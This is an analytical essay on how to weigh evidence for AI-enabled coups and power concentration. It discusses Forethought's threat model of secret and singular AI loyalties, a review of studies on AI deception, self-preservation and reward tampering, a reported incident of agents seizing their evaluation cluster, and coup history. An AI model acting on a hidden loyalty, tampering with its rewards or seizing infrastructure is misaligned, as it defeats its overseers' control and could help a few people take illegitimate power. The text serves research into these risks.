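# Evidence Standards for Claims of AI-Enabled Concentration of Power

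## The claim and its parts

AI-enabled concentration of power is a possible future in which a very small group uses advanced AI to take control of a state, or of the whole world, and nobody else can take it back. Power has concentrated many times before, through conquest, inheritance, monopoly and coups, but even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Several researchers now argue that AI could do these people's jobs, and that a ruler with such AI would have little reason to keep anyone else content. No such takeover has happened, so the case for the claim rests on arguments about what AI will be able to do and on what people have done in roughly similar positions.

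### The Forethought report

The strongest published version of the claim is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, made possible by advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues argue that a few people, or just one, could carry out such a coup even in an established democracy, and might then stay in power indefinitely. They worry most about the people who run governments, armies or frontier developers (the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models).

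The report's whole argument depends on AI far stronger than the systems of April 2025. This AI would outperform top human experts at weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The report does not say when such AI will arrive, only that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. The number of AI systems matters as much as their ability. If they matched the human brain's efficiency per unit of computation by 2030, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. Whoever directed them could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now.

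Singular loyalty is one of three risk factors that connect AI of this kind to a coup. It means that AI systems openly obey one person or office instead of the law or an institution. In one of Forethought's illustrations, tension with a rival power is rising, and the military buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey his orders. The developers hurriedly train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. The means for a coup can therefore exist even if nobody planned one. This ambiguity is hard to remove because laws, norms and instructions often conflict, and a system that refused every doubtful order would be much less useful.

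Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to advance one actor's interests while appearing to serve others. In the typical scenario, a chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI tells these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually a descendant runs military equipment. Forethought concedes that this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was crude and easy to discover. The argument relies on two expected changes. Automated AI research would remove the human engineers who might notice, and outside auditors with weaker AI might fail to find what a developer with stronger AI had hidden. Forethought also concedes that detection methods will improve, so this part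 of the case depends on whether concealment improves faster.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. This can happen if rising costs, a runaway lead or a government merger leaves only one or two developers, or if a developer's security rules shut out the staff but not the chief executive. Exclusive access is dangerous even before ministries and armies have put AI to work, whereas singular and secret loyalties are dangerous mainly afterward. A person with exclusive access could design weapons without human engineers, hack into other people's military systems, or get far better political advice than any opponent. It also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create, because an executive with the best AI can plant a secret loyalty that no one else is equipped to find.

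The report deliberately makes no claim about how many people in these positions would try to seize power. It describes an opportunity and suggests that opportunity and intention may be connected, since leaders might consider seizing power only once they see a clear chance. If so, the number of people who want to seize power today is a poor guide to how many would want to later.

### Seven premises

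As a single thesis, the claim is awkward to test, because a reader can easily take good evidence for one part as evidence for the rest. Forethought's argument breaks down into seven statements, any of which could turn out false while the others hold:

1. Capability: AI becomes better than top human experts at the tasks that matter for taking power.
2. Replacement: AI can do the work of the people on whom rulers depend, and institutions actually hand that work over.
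3. Control by a few: a handful of people can direct the most capable systems, through singular loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access.
4. Decisiveness: this control is decisive control, which no rival, institution or coalition could overturn.
5. Concealment: others do not detect what is happening in time to stop it.
6. Attempt: someone in a position to seize power tries.
7. Permanence: the result lasts, past the loss of allies and popular support and perhaps past the ruler's own death.

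Forethought focuses mostly on capability and control by a few. It leaves open whether anyone would make the attempt, and says permanence could follow.

Different routes depend on different premises. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI while the press protests and officials resign. Concealment hardly matters because everyone can see it happening, so the claim depends on whether the protests, the courts and the army could still stop him. A chief executive without public office is in a weaker position because, as *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, points out, a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and can intervene. This is the main reason the essay gives for rating routes through company leaders alone as less likely. The two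 largest routes on its list both run through governments: an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

### What "power" and "extreme" mean

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. Under this definition, money, computing capacity and capable AI models are only sources of power, because a firm can have plenty of all three and still lose every dispute with the state that licenses it.

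"Extreme" is harder to define, and sources use it differently. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order must be one that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers (Hadshar, April 2025, updated December 2025), describes a more sweeping outcome, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. The essay by nonplus puts the number at fewer than 25 people in control of the future.

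These definitions differ. A junta of 30 that ruled the planet forever would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition but not the headcount one. A permanent dictatorship in one medium-sized country would meet neither, though it would count as an AI-enabled coup if AI had made it possible. The Forethought report mainly analyses an event smaller than "extreme power concentration" in any of these senses, so a reader can accept the report without accepting the larger claim.

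Power today is far less concentrated than in any of the scenarios these claims describe. According to 80,000 Hours, no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output, and no company for as much as 1 percent. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion a year against world output of $110 trillion, or about 0.6 percent. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys and resells, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. Hadshar thinks a country would need to start with more than half of world output before it could simply outgrow everyone else. Political power is distributed less evenly, with over two billion people living in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections.

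### Four claims that people run together

| Claim | What would be true | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | A few firms sell most AI models, chips or computing capacity | None in full; it bears on control by a few |
| Gradual loss of checks | Elections and courts carry on, but rulers no longer need anyone's consent | Capability, replacement, control by a few |
| Coup in one country | A small group illegitimately takes over a state | Those three, plus decisiveness inside that state and an attempt; on some routes, concealment |
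| Lasting control of the world | A small group rules everywhere and nobody can remove it | Decisiveness against every other state, and permanence, whatever the route |

In the gradual version of the claim, power concentrates without a plot or a single decisive event, so a search for plots would miss it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America in which people get rich, vote for whoever offers the nicest material benefits, and do not mind that a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Dean Ball similarly warns in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that humans can be on the way to disempowerment while routine voting continues.

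Writers can easily slide from one of these claims to another. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* (2026), a commentary on inequality, moves in one sentence from the political influence of billionaires to decisions that could determine "the fate of humanity". The surrounding evidence concerns wealth, media ownership and public services.

Nvidia's dominance of the AI chip market is poor evidence that anyone could gain lasting control of the world. According to Stead and Hobbs, its chips made up 83 percent of that market by value in the first quarter of 2026, which is about as concentrated as a large market gets. But Nvidia sells its chips to firms that compete with one another, and three of its customers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. It also relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces around 90 percent of the most advanced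 semiconductors, to make its chips. Its dominance therefore gives it a great deal of money and some influence over who gets chips first, but no control over what anyone's AI does. The 83 percent figure is not evidence about whether robots can replace soldiers, whether a lead in AI would defeat a foreign army, or whether anyone intends to seek lasting control. We would expect the same figure if Nvidia were heading for an ordinary antitrust case.

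A competitive AI market also doesn't rule out concentration of power. A head of state with an obedient robot army could stage a coup in a country where dozens of firms sold chips and models. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading developer, but still serious with several.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that even a successful coup would leave its leaders far from controlling the world, because no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. The shortest path to world control would be a seizure of power in the United States or China while that country led the world in AI.

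### People with AI, or AI itself

A related claim concerns AI systems taking control for themselves. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defends it in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. His main evidence is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take full control.

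If he is right about the training, an AI takeover is more likely, but a human plot is harder to carry out because the plotter needs AI that reliably obeys. The estimates by nonplus assume that developers have solved this problem, and 80,000 Hours lists fear of disobedient AI as one reason a power-seeker might hold back. The same evidence can therefore support the first claim and undermine the second, and anyone who adds up evidence of "AI takeover" without asking who ends up in charge will miscount it. Forethought has a partial answer. If the AI only pretends to be obedient, the plotter will not know to hold back, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI removes the plotter too.

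When deciding what an experiment shows, it matters a lot whether the AI in question obeys. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* records two complaints about distinguishing human from AI power-seeking: most takeovers would involve both, so they would look blurry at the time, and either way we would have lost most of the value of the future. Both may be fair, but neither helps with interpreting an experiment.

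### Who holds the claim, and who doubts it

Besides Forethought, 80,000 Hours also holds the claim and ranks extreme power concentration as its number two problem, according to Forethought. So does the AI Futures Project of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario *AI 2027* ends either with humans losing control of AI or with a few executives and politicians holding unprecedented power. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) quotes the group's more recent warning that a handful of people, perhaps only one, could control the world's only army of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in a personal capacity, calls this category of risk the largest and most serious in the long run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named power concentrating in a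 single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he and Greg Brockman also write that commercial competition helps prevent such concentration, a view that suits OpenAI's commercial interests.

These judgements were not all reached independently. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on their draft, and 80,000 Hours told Forethought that Forethought's research was a main influence on the ranking. The agreement between these publications should therefore count as roughly one opinion. The field is also fairly small, and in 2025 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem.

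The published doubts are mostly about other claims. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe come from no validated model or method, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them. Its subject is human extinction, but the objection also applies to numbers like the 23 percent that nonplus gives for extreme concentration, which by the essay's own account rests on gut estimates and a simple model fed with more gut estimates. It does not apply to the argument about soldiers and obedient robots, which contains no number. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two veterans of environmental controversies, argues from their experience that new risks usually look more like old ones than either alarmists or their critics admit. It sees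 little evidence that the agents in the OpenAI incident acted of their own volition, but accepts that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with AI as a tool. It calls for a careful look at the actual pathways to disaster, which a believer in AI-enabled coups could also support.

80,000 Hours' own profile includes the more pointed objections. The ceiling on skills such as persuasion or AI research might be low. AI that improves AI might give only a small boost, so that no developer gets far ahead or stays there. And the people who have power now, including voters and the press, will fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

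## What it takes to accept such a claim

Evidence that AI's persuasive power is limited, or that the press would resist strongly, would make the claim less likely, while a working demonstration of an AI with a secret loyalty would make it more likely. None of these would prove or refute the claim, so a reader has to judge how much each should change its probability and can combine the changes using Bayes' rule.

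### How evidence changes a belief

The rule starts from a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. It is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19, since the claim is true in one case for every 19 in which it is false. The evidence comes in as a likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence:

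posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outside auditor checks a new AI model for a secret loyalty, and before the audit a reader puts the chance that the model has one at 5 percent. The auditor's method raises an alarm on 80 percent of models that have a secret loyalty and on 10 percent of models that don't. (These numbers are hypothetical.) If the alarm goes off, the likelihood ratio is 8, so the reader's odds move from 1 to 19 up to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 percent. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 have a secret loyalty and set off 80 alarms, while the other 1,900 set off 190 false ones, so only 80 of the 270 alarms are real.

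People often expect a higher figure because they look at the 80 percent and forget how low the starting probability was. A reader who started at one in a thousand would still be below 1 percent after the alarm. *Introduction to Bayes' Rule Odds Form* applies the same reasoning to patients who test positive for a disease. If the alarm had stayed silent, a reader who started at 5 percent would have dropped to about 1 percent, because silence is four and a half times as likely when there is nothing to find.

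An observation that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the reader's confidence in the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Nvidia's share of the chip market does little to undermine the competing explanations, so its ratio is close to 1. If the auditor runs the same test again and gets the same alarm, the reader can't multiply the odds by 8 a second time, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause one again.

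### Is the claim extraordinary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence in 1979, while discussing levitation and alien visitors. The saying is correct in terms of odds. If a claim starts at one in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a thousand only brings it to about one in a thousand. But the evidence doesn't have to be of any special kind. Sean McMahon argues in *Carl Sagan was wrong* that ordinary evidence is enough even for bizarre claims. The arithmetic supports him to the extent that three independent observations that each favour a claim by 10 to 1 together favour it by 1,000 to 1.

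The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof does harm when someone calls a claim extraordinary without arguing that it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises, including one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He states the saying but not the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, and without that premise the saying has no bearing on AI. Andreessen was arguing about extinction, but anyone who used the same argument against claims of AI-enabled coups would also need to show that those claims are extraordinary.

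The saying descends from David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748), which argues that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and that a report of a miracle deserves belief only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Hume also discusses a case much closer to AI, in which an Indian prince who has always lived in the heat hears about the effects of frost and refuses to believe it. Hume thinks the prince reasons well, and calls freezing an extraordinary event that requires "pretty strong testimony". But he doesn't consider it a miracle, because the prince has only seen water in warm places. Watching water cool wouldn't have prepared him for this, since it stays completely liquid until it reaches the freezing point.

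David Deming's *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict exactly that claim. A merely novel claim doesn't qualify. People had watched countless stones fall, but this was never evidence against flying machines, because stones have no engines or wings. Deming also writes that if even one parameter of an experiment changes, a thousand earlier failures stop counting against the next attempt. That can't be right as it stands, because the inventor of a perpetual motion machine could then dismiss every past failure by changing one part. Past failures count less only to the extent that the new case differs in ways that matter. Hume's position is more sensible, since he lets the prince ask for strong evidence about frost without treating frost as a violation of nature.

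By Hume's standard, most of the claim about AI and power is ordinary. Small groups have seized states many times, so it takes no unusual evidence to believe that a general or a president might try. The new part is that machines might do the work of soldiers and officials. No past ruler had such machines, so the historical record is as limited a guide as warm weather was to Hume's Indian prince, who doubted that water could freeze. Partial automation may not tell us much either, because a ruler who can replace nine in ten soldiers still needs the loyalty of the rest.

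A claim that AI could enable lasting control of the whole world should start from a lower prior than a claim about a coup in one country, because it requires prevailing over every other state and then keeping power permanently. Nobody has ever controlled the whole world, and some of the things that broke up past empires, such as quarrels over succession, could persist even with obedient machines. How much lower the prior should be depends on which past cases count as comparable.

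### Chains and routes

A claim that depends on several premises holds only if all of them are true. The claim that AI could enable a coup in one country depends on at least five: capability, replacement, control by a few, decisiveness inside that state, and an attempt. If each has a 60 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. A reader can therefore think every premise more likely than not and still be right to think the conclusion improbable.

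A coup may happen in more than one way, however. If a coup by a head of government, one by a general and one by an AI company's chief executive each have an 8 percent chance, and the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 22 percent.

Both figures change if the parts depend on one another, but in opposite directions. One underlying fact, such as whether AI gets far beyond human ability, might affect all five premises. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true when that fact holds and a 30 percent chance when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely, each premise still has a 60 percent chance overall. But the chance that all five are true is now about 30 percent, because they are likely to be true together when the fact holds. Multiplying the five separate chances would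 give 8 percent, which is too low by nearly a factor of four. Dependence between routes instead lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If all three routes need the same first two premises, they tend to fail together, and that chance drops from 22 percent to about 19.

People who argue about AI taking over by itself have disputed this arithmetic for years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy", which combines three mistakes: updating too little after assuming that the earlier stages happened, ignoring alternative routes, and giving every stage a middling probability, so that a long enough list can push any estimate towards zero. Max Harms, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, accuses the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog of all three. The blogger estimates a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30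 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30 percent chance that better methods also fail, a 40 percent chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it could then defeat humanity, which multiply to 2.6 percent.

That chain omits misuse, where the danger comes from the person directing an AI that obeys. The blogger separately puts this risk at 8 percent, three times the figure for the whole chain, and it is the route closest to the claim about concentrated power. An estimate of AI risk that covers only AI disobeying its operators can therefore leave out most of the risk its author sees.

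The blogger replies that people also err in the other direction, by failing to multiply. Five stages at 80 percent each have a combined probability of only about one in three. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in stages in 2021, makes a similar defence in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He accepts that multiple-stage fallacies raise real questions, but says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. His critics remain unpersuaded. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent by 2070 but calls that number much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* traces the problem to the framing, which asks how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

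Whether a chain of premises is a fair way to describe the risk of a coup depends on how safeguards work. It is fair if soldiers who refuse orders can stop a coup by themselves, because a plotter then needs everything to go right. But if a country needs its courts, army and auditors all to hold, the plotter needs only one of them to fail, and a chain will make the danger look too small. A single attempt may be very likely to fail, but many potential plotters in many countries over several decades add up to a lot of attempts.

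Vivid scenarios cause the opposite error. Forethought's story about military robots includes a rival power and a hurried training run. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less probable, because every added condition must also hold. Hume identified part of the cause, which is that the pleasure of surprise and wonder inclines people to believe. It is sensible to ask which details the argument depends on and to estimate the probability of those. Forethought's argument depends on robots that will follow an illegal order, but not on the rival power.

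### Who owes an argument

Sagan put the burden of proof on those who make a claim. This is fair to a sceptic who says only that nobody has shown the claim to be true, since that asserts very little. Many sceptics go further and call the claim false, or too unlikely to matter, which is itself a prediction. Harms points out that the story in which humans remain in power also rests on assumptions that could fail. For concentration of power, these would include armies keeping enough human soldiers to refuse an illegal order, and rivals keeping up with whoever leads in AI. Someone who gives the claim a 1 percent chance has taken a position on these questions, as has someone who gives it 50 percent.

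The usual sceptical argument is that the evidence hasn't turned up. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues in Bayesian terms that 60 years without AI that improves itself or strategically works against people should make us more sceptical of near-term catastrophe. Absence of evidence does count against a claim, but only to the extent that we would have expected evidence by now if the claim were true. People who think the danger begins with AI that outperforms top experts would not have expected evidence of it in 1970 or 2000. Most of those 60 years therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and only the last few can be strong evidence. The incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a computing cluster has since made it harder to claim that the evidence is absent.

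The same paper lists power concentration among the harms that AI is already causing, but the term there refers to concentrated computing power. That is the claim about markets, which needs much less evidence than a claim about coups.

People who make such claims also have duties. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for researchers who make safety claims, which includes openness, attempts to break their own results, and audits of their uncertainty. The code is meant to supplement a 2021 essay by Alex Flint, who argued for precaution partly because rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past but left open how researchers should justify their claims. A developer that announces its model has no hidden loyalties is also making a safety claim, so such a code would apply to people who reassure the public as well as those who warn it.

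In a fair division of the burden of proof, the claimant would say which of the four claims they are making, which premises it needs, and what observation would count against it. A sceptic who thinks the claim is false would say which premise fails and why. Action can be justified without meeting the burden for belief, since a government can sensibly take precautions against something it considers only 8 percent likely.

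### A ladder of evidence

Risk analysts rank their assessments by how fully they deal with uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using one such ranking, by Paté-Cornell, for AI. Evidence can also be ranked by where it comes from, which gives five levels: an argument or model, a laboratory demonstration, a measurement of deployed systems, a real incident, and a record of repeated incidents.

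An argument can reveal a route that nobody had thought of and identify the premises it needs. Most of Forethought's case is of this kind. Even a mathematical proof can leave open whether its premises hold in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, for agents that learn from rewards, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping many options open. The proof doesn't establish whether any model that developers train behaves like the agents in the theorem.

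A laboratory demonstration can establish that something is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the thing happens elsewhere. The review by Uuk and colleagues illustrates the gap. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, in which a model makes and maintains copies of itself. Three of its authors independently scored each study on construct validity (whether the experiment measures the property or something that merely resembles it), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment), and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative. Mostly cautionary scores made a property weakly plausible or weakly implausible,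 depending on the direction of the results.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No study achieved high external validity. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, models learned to exploit a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. They did this less than 1 percent of the time, but further training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that models can generalise in this way, but not whether they would without that series of tasks.

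Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, and say explicitly that it is not a probability. It isn't a likelihood ratio either, because their rule gives the label "speculative" both to a positive result from an artificial setting and to a study that finds no evidence, though these should change a reader's belief by different amounts. They acknowledge this and tell readers to consider the direction as well as the label.

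Their sample has biases in both directions. It favours influential studies, which tend to report striking results, and it covers models only up to mid-2025, more than a year ago. There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn about the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible to run. Evidence about those properties would then stay weak whether or not the danger was real.

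Measurements of deployed systems can show how common something is. For concentration of power, they could include the share of a ministry's work that AI does, or how often models in daily use obey orders they should refuse. These measurements describe current systems under current conditions, so they provide little evidence about stronger ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes testing whether a system has a dangerous capability from testing whether it would use it. This distinction matters less for coups than for rogue AI, because a human plotter supplies the intention.

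A real incident shows that safeguards failed in practice. But people can disagree about the cause of a single case, as Christiano and Breakthrough Journal do about the OpenAI agents, and one case can't show how often such failures happen. Uuk and colleagues also warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or recover from, so having few recorded incidents is only mildly reassuring.

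A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, so estimating one requires a record of repeated cases. Ordinary coups have such a record, but AI-enabled coups don't. Lasting control of the world could never have one, because the first case would rule out any others. Parts of the claim can still be supported by stronger kinds of evidence. For example, researchers can study many past attempts to seize power, though the claim that control would be permanent may only ever be supported by argument.

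### From concentration to catastrophe

Strong evidence for every part of such a claim would not settle whether the parts fit together. Sienicki and Sienicki include concentration of power among the possible pathways to a civilisational catastrophe, but say that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. An account of such a pathway has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Each step needs its own argument, even when the evidence for the others is good.

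Forethought's report meets this test fairly well for a coup in one country. It argues that loyal machines would turn influence into force, and that replacing soldiers and officials would remove the people whose refusal would normally stop a coup. This covers both parts of the explanation, though it is still only an argument. The report explains less fully why no later generation, foreign state or rival inside the regime could undo the result.

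The review by Uuk and colleagues can't fill that gap because it assesses a different claim. They define control from the developer's point of view, so a model that faithfully helped a chief executive plan a coup would count as fully under control. Some of their findings still apply, since persuasion is useful to a human plotter, as they note, and a secret loyalty requires a model that can deceive people strategically. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, since there is no validated model of how they combine.

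Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability that AI will cause extinction. They suggest replacing that question with narrower ones that researchers can study, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often intervention then works. For an AI-enabled coup, that would mean estimating the chance that an audit finds a loyalty planted in an AI system while someone can still act on it, and the chance that a court or an army could then stop the plotter. An audit that finds the loyalty only after robots have replaced the soldiers would count as a failure.

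## What past seizures of power show

Coups are the best-documented part of the claim about AI and power. Political scientists have compiled lists of successful and failed coups going back to the 1940s. Readers can use them to check how often people tried to seize a state, how often they succeeded, and whose help they needed.

### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) introduced a list that many later researchers have built on. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By 2024 the list contained 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, according to *Coups and regimes*, an online study that uses it. Powell and Thyne added another attempt, in Niger, on the day it happened in August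 2026. They have announced substantial revisions, so the totals will change.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a longer list, the *Coup d'État Project*. Its latest version, from February 2026, has 1,161 events since 1945: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies that stopped short of an attempt. Much of the difference in length comes from coding decisions. In one update, the Cline Center added 66 events after reviewing cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

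The Cline Center also counts auto-coups, in which a leader who already holds office seizes or keeps power illegally. It codes the assault on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a coup by dissidents. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes auto-coups because it requires an attempt to unseat the sitting leader. Their list would therefore omit the scenario of a popular president who fills the government with loyal AI, even if it had happened. It would also omit a takeover by a company executive with no position in the state and, because they count only overt attempts, one that nobody noticed.

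In both lists, around half of the attempts succeeded. The true rate may be lower, because newspapers are less likely to report a plot that collapses quietly than one that topples a president.

Military coup attempts became much rarer after the Cold War. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) identified 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which only 54 date from 2000 or later. The rate fell from about 8.5 a year before 2000 to 3 a year afterwards. Africa has since had a new wave, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successful takeovers and five failures there between 2020 and December 2025.

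Coups have hardly ever succeeded in rich, long-established democracies. Albrecht and colleagues found 477 coup attempts, 229 of them successful. Europe, including its dictatorships, had 15 of the attempts and 4 of the successes. Age alone hasn't protected democracies, since Chile had held regular elections for four decades when its generals took over in 1973. In *What Is the Coup d'État?*, the first chapter of his handbook on coups, the strategist Edward Luttwak argues that a plotter takes over a few offices and relies on everyone below to go on following orders. In the most advanced countries, he argues, officials use their own judgement about which orders are proper, so a plotter who seizes the top offices can't count on their obedience.

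### Why some coups succeed

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers on the two sides belong to the same army and don't want a civil war. Each mostly wants to avoid ending up on the losing side, so they try to guess which way everyone else will go. Singh rejects two other explanations of who wins a coup, that it is the side with more force or the side with more support.

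A hypothetical example shows why officers' expectations about whether a coup will succeed matter more than their opinions of it. Suppose an officer loses 10 points for being on the losing side and 2 points for acting against his convictions. Let p be the probability that the coup succeeds. An officer who dislikes the plotters expects to lose 10 × (1 − p) + 2 points by joining and 10 × p by staying loyal, so he should join if p is above 0.6. An officer who likes the plotters loses the 2 points for staying loyal instead, so he should join if p is above 0.4. Convictions therefore affect the decision only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Once officers think the coup has a 70 percent chance, its opponents join too, which makes it more likely to succeed.

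This explains why plotters rush to the broadcasting station. According to Singh, they should use the airtime to convince everyone that they have already won, rather than to justify themselves. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he says that such announcements are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

Singh supports the theory with a game-theoretic model, statistics on every known attempt from 1950 to 2000, and case studies. Seven of the cases are from Ghana, where he interviewed officers who had taken part on either side. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. His eighth case is the Soviet coup of August 1991. According to Orbach's (2017) retelling in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's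 side convinced the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

The 1991 case is good evidence against the theory that force decides, which predicts the opposite result. The statistics are weaker evidence. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, and Albrecht and colleagues found that political insiders succeeded in 76 percent of their attempts, against 29 percent for other officers. Singh argues that senior people can more easily make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. But generals also command more troops, so the theory that force decides also predicts this gap.

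Reviewers have found other weaknesses. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh says nearly succeeded through control of information. It collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination. The same review suggests that a regime's popularity may determine whether a plotter's message is believable. Orbach objects that Singh's sample leaves out the coups of the 1930s and 1940s. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied the centre of the city, and some senior generals wavered until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down. Almost nobody would defy an emperor they considered divine. Such beliefs limit what an officer can expect others to do, so they are compatible with a coordination game but not with Singh's claim that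 ideology doesn't matter.

Turkey's failed coup in 2016 counts against the advice about broadcasting. The plotters occupied a television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan appeared by video call on another channel and brought crowds into the streets. The plotters had also failed to win over the army's leadership. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*, the chief of staff refused to join and the plotters held him hostage until other officers freed him. Henri Barkey, a specialist on Turkey, told the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that too few soldiers were on the streets and many didn't seem to know why they were there.

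### How few people it takes

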